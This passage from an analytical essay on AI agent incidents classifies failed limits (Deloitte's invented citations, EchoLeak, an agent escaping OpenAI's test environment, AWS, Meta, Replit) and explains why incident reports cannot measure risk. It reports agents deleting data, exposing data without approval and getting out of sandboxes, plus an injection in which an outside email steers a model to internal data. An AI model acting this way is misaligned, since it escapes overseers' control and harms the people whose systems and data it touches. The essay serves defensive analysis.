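| Deloitte | Misplaced: formal approval covered code analysis only | A catalogue search for every cited work |
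| EchoLeak | Sound if the filters covered every route | A window that loads nothing from outside |
| OpenAI's test | Sound if the permitted server only delivered packages | Separate read-only copies of the packages, with no connection to any other system |
| Anthropic's tests | Sound if the testers had configured them correctly | An automatic test of the boundary before each run |

The classification depends on how one describes the limit. If the Financial Times is right, the limit in the AWS case seems better described as "misplaced" than as a sound limit that depended on correct permissions, because the usual second approval would have given a person the chance to stop the change even with the wrong role.

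The missing limits were the easiest to add once somebody noticed. Replit announced its main fix within 72 hours, and restricting one login covers every command the model could send through it. Misplaced limits are harder to find because a review process already exists. AWS had peer review and the Australian department had assessed Deloitte's proposal for AI, so nobody had an obvious reason to ask whether the dangerous work went through either. The problem with the sound limits was an unexamined fact about their surroundings, and the check in the table also depends on assumptions. A window that loads nothing still needs correct code, and a server is isolated from other systems only if somebody has removed its connections to them.

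Better models would help with some of these failures and make others worse. Deloitte's staff used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and newer models may invent fewer citations. A more capable agent might have given the Meta engineer correct advice or found a repair that left the AWS environment in place. But a less capable agent, unable to find unknown flaws in software, would have stayed inside OpenAI's test environment, however careless the configuration. Companies that rely on isolation therefore have to examine it again when they change the model, even if they change nothing else.

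None of the cases involves a design with a plan fixed in advance, such as CaMeL, but such designs may be too rare to have had many accidents, so this is not evidence that they are safe in use. EchoLeak is the kind of failure they are meant to prevent. Ravia describes EchoLeak's central flaw as an email from outside the company directing the model to data from inside it. Microsoft's FIDES uses labels to control such flows, but Microsoft listed it as research in its 2025 post.

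### What incidents cannot show

An incident can show that an assumption was false, but not how often the same thing will happen again. Suppose people run agents $N$ times in a year, a run causes harm with probability $p$, and someone notices and reports the harm with probability $r$. The expected number of reports is

$$R = N\,p\,r.$$

The public sees roughly $R$ and knows none of the other three. If reports rise, agents may have become more dangerous, people may be using them more, or journalists may have become more interested. Use has certainly grown. Monthly downloads of agent tools in Stein's data rose about 175-fold in just over a year. If runs had grown as fast and reports had risen tenfold, reported harm per run would have fallen by about 94%.

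The missing denominator also prevents a comparison with people. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may well be true, but an outsider would need the number of changes and mistakes made with and without those tools to check it, and Amazon has not published those figures.

Failures that are easy to see are also more likely to be reported. People notice a deleted database within minutes, while the victim of a successful theft through a flaw like EchoLeak might have nothing to report. All the cases from ordinary use involve mistakes or agents that did more than they were asked to, and the only attack by an outsider is a demonstration by researchers. Attackers try not to be noticed, so the lack of real attacks among these cases doesn't mean that attackers are the smaller danger.

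Several records of an incident may rest on a single account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* describes the Meta case as an allegation from press reports. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), which an AI system wrote, states as fact that the agent acted without approval. It also wrongly refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", when The Information had described an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw. Both entries rest on The Information's reporting, so they are not separate confirmations.

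The people who know most about an incident usually have a stake in how it is described. Amazon and Meta each blamed an employee, which protects the reputation of their agents. Aim Security recommended its own product as protection against attacks like the one it had found. These accounts may still be true, and their technical details can often be checked, but the cause they name deserves less trust than their description of what happened.

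This record shows almost none of the cases where a limit worked. If the drafting assistant's harness rejects an injected payment call, the clerk may never hear about it, and no newspaper will report it. Many of the harnesses that Hu examined might not record the attempt.

A company can fill part of this gap for its own agents. Amazon says it reviews operational incidents whether or not they affected customers, which lets its engineers learn from failures that did no damage. The invoice company could similarly count every run, log every call that the harness or the bank refuses, and record which drafts the clerk rejects and why. It could then compare the number of refused payment calls with the number of runs to see how often an agent tries to do something it was built not to do.
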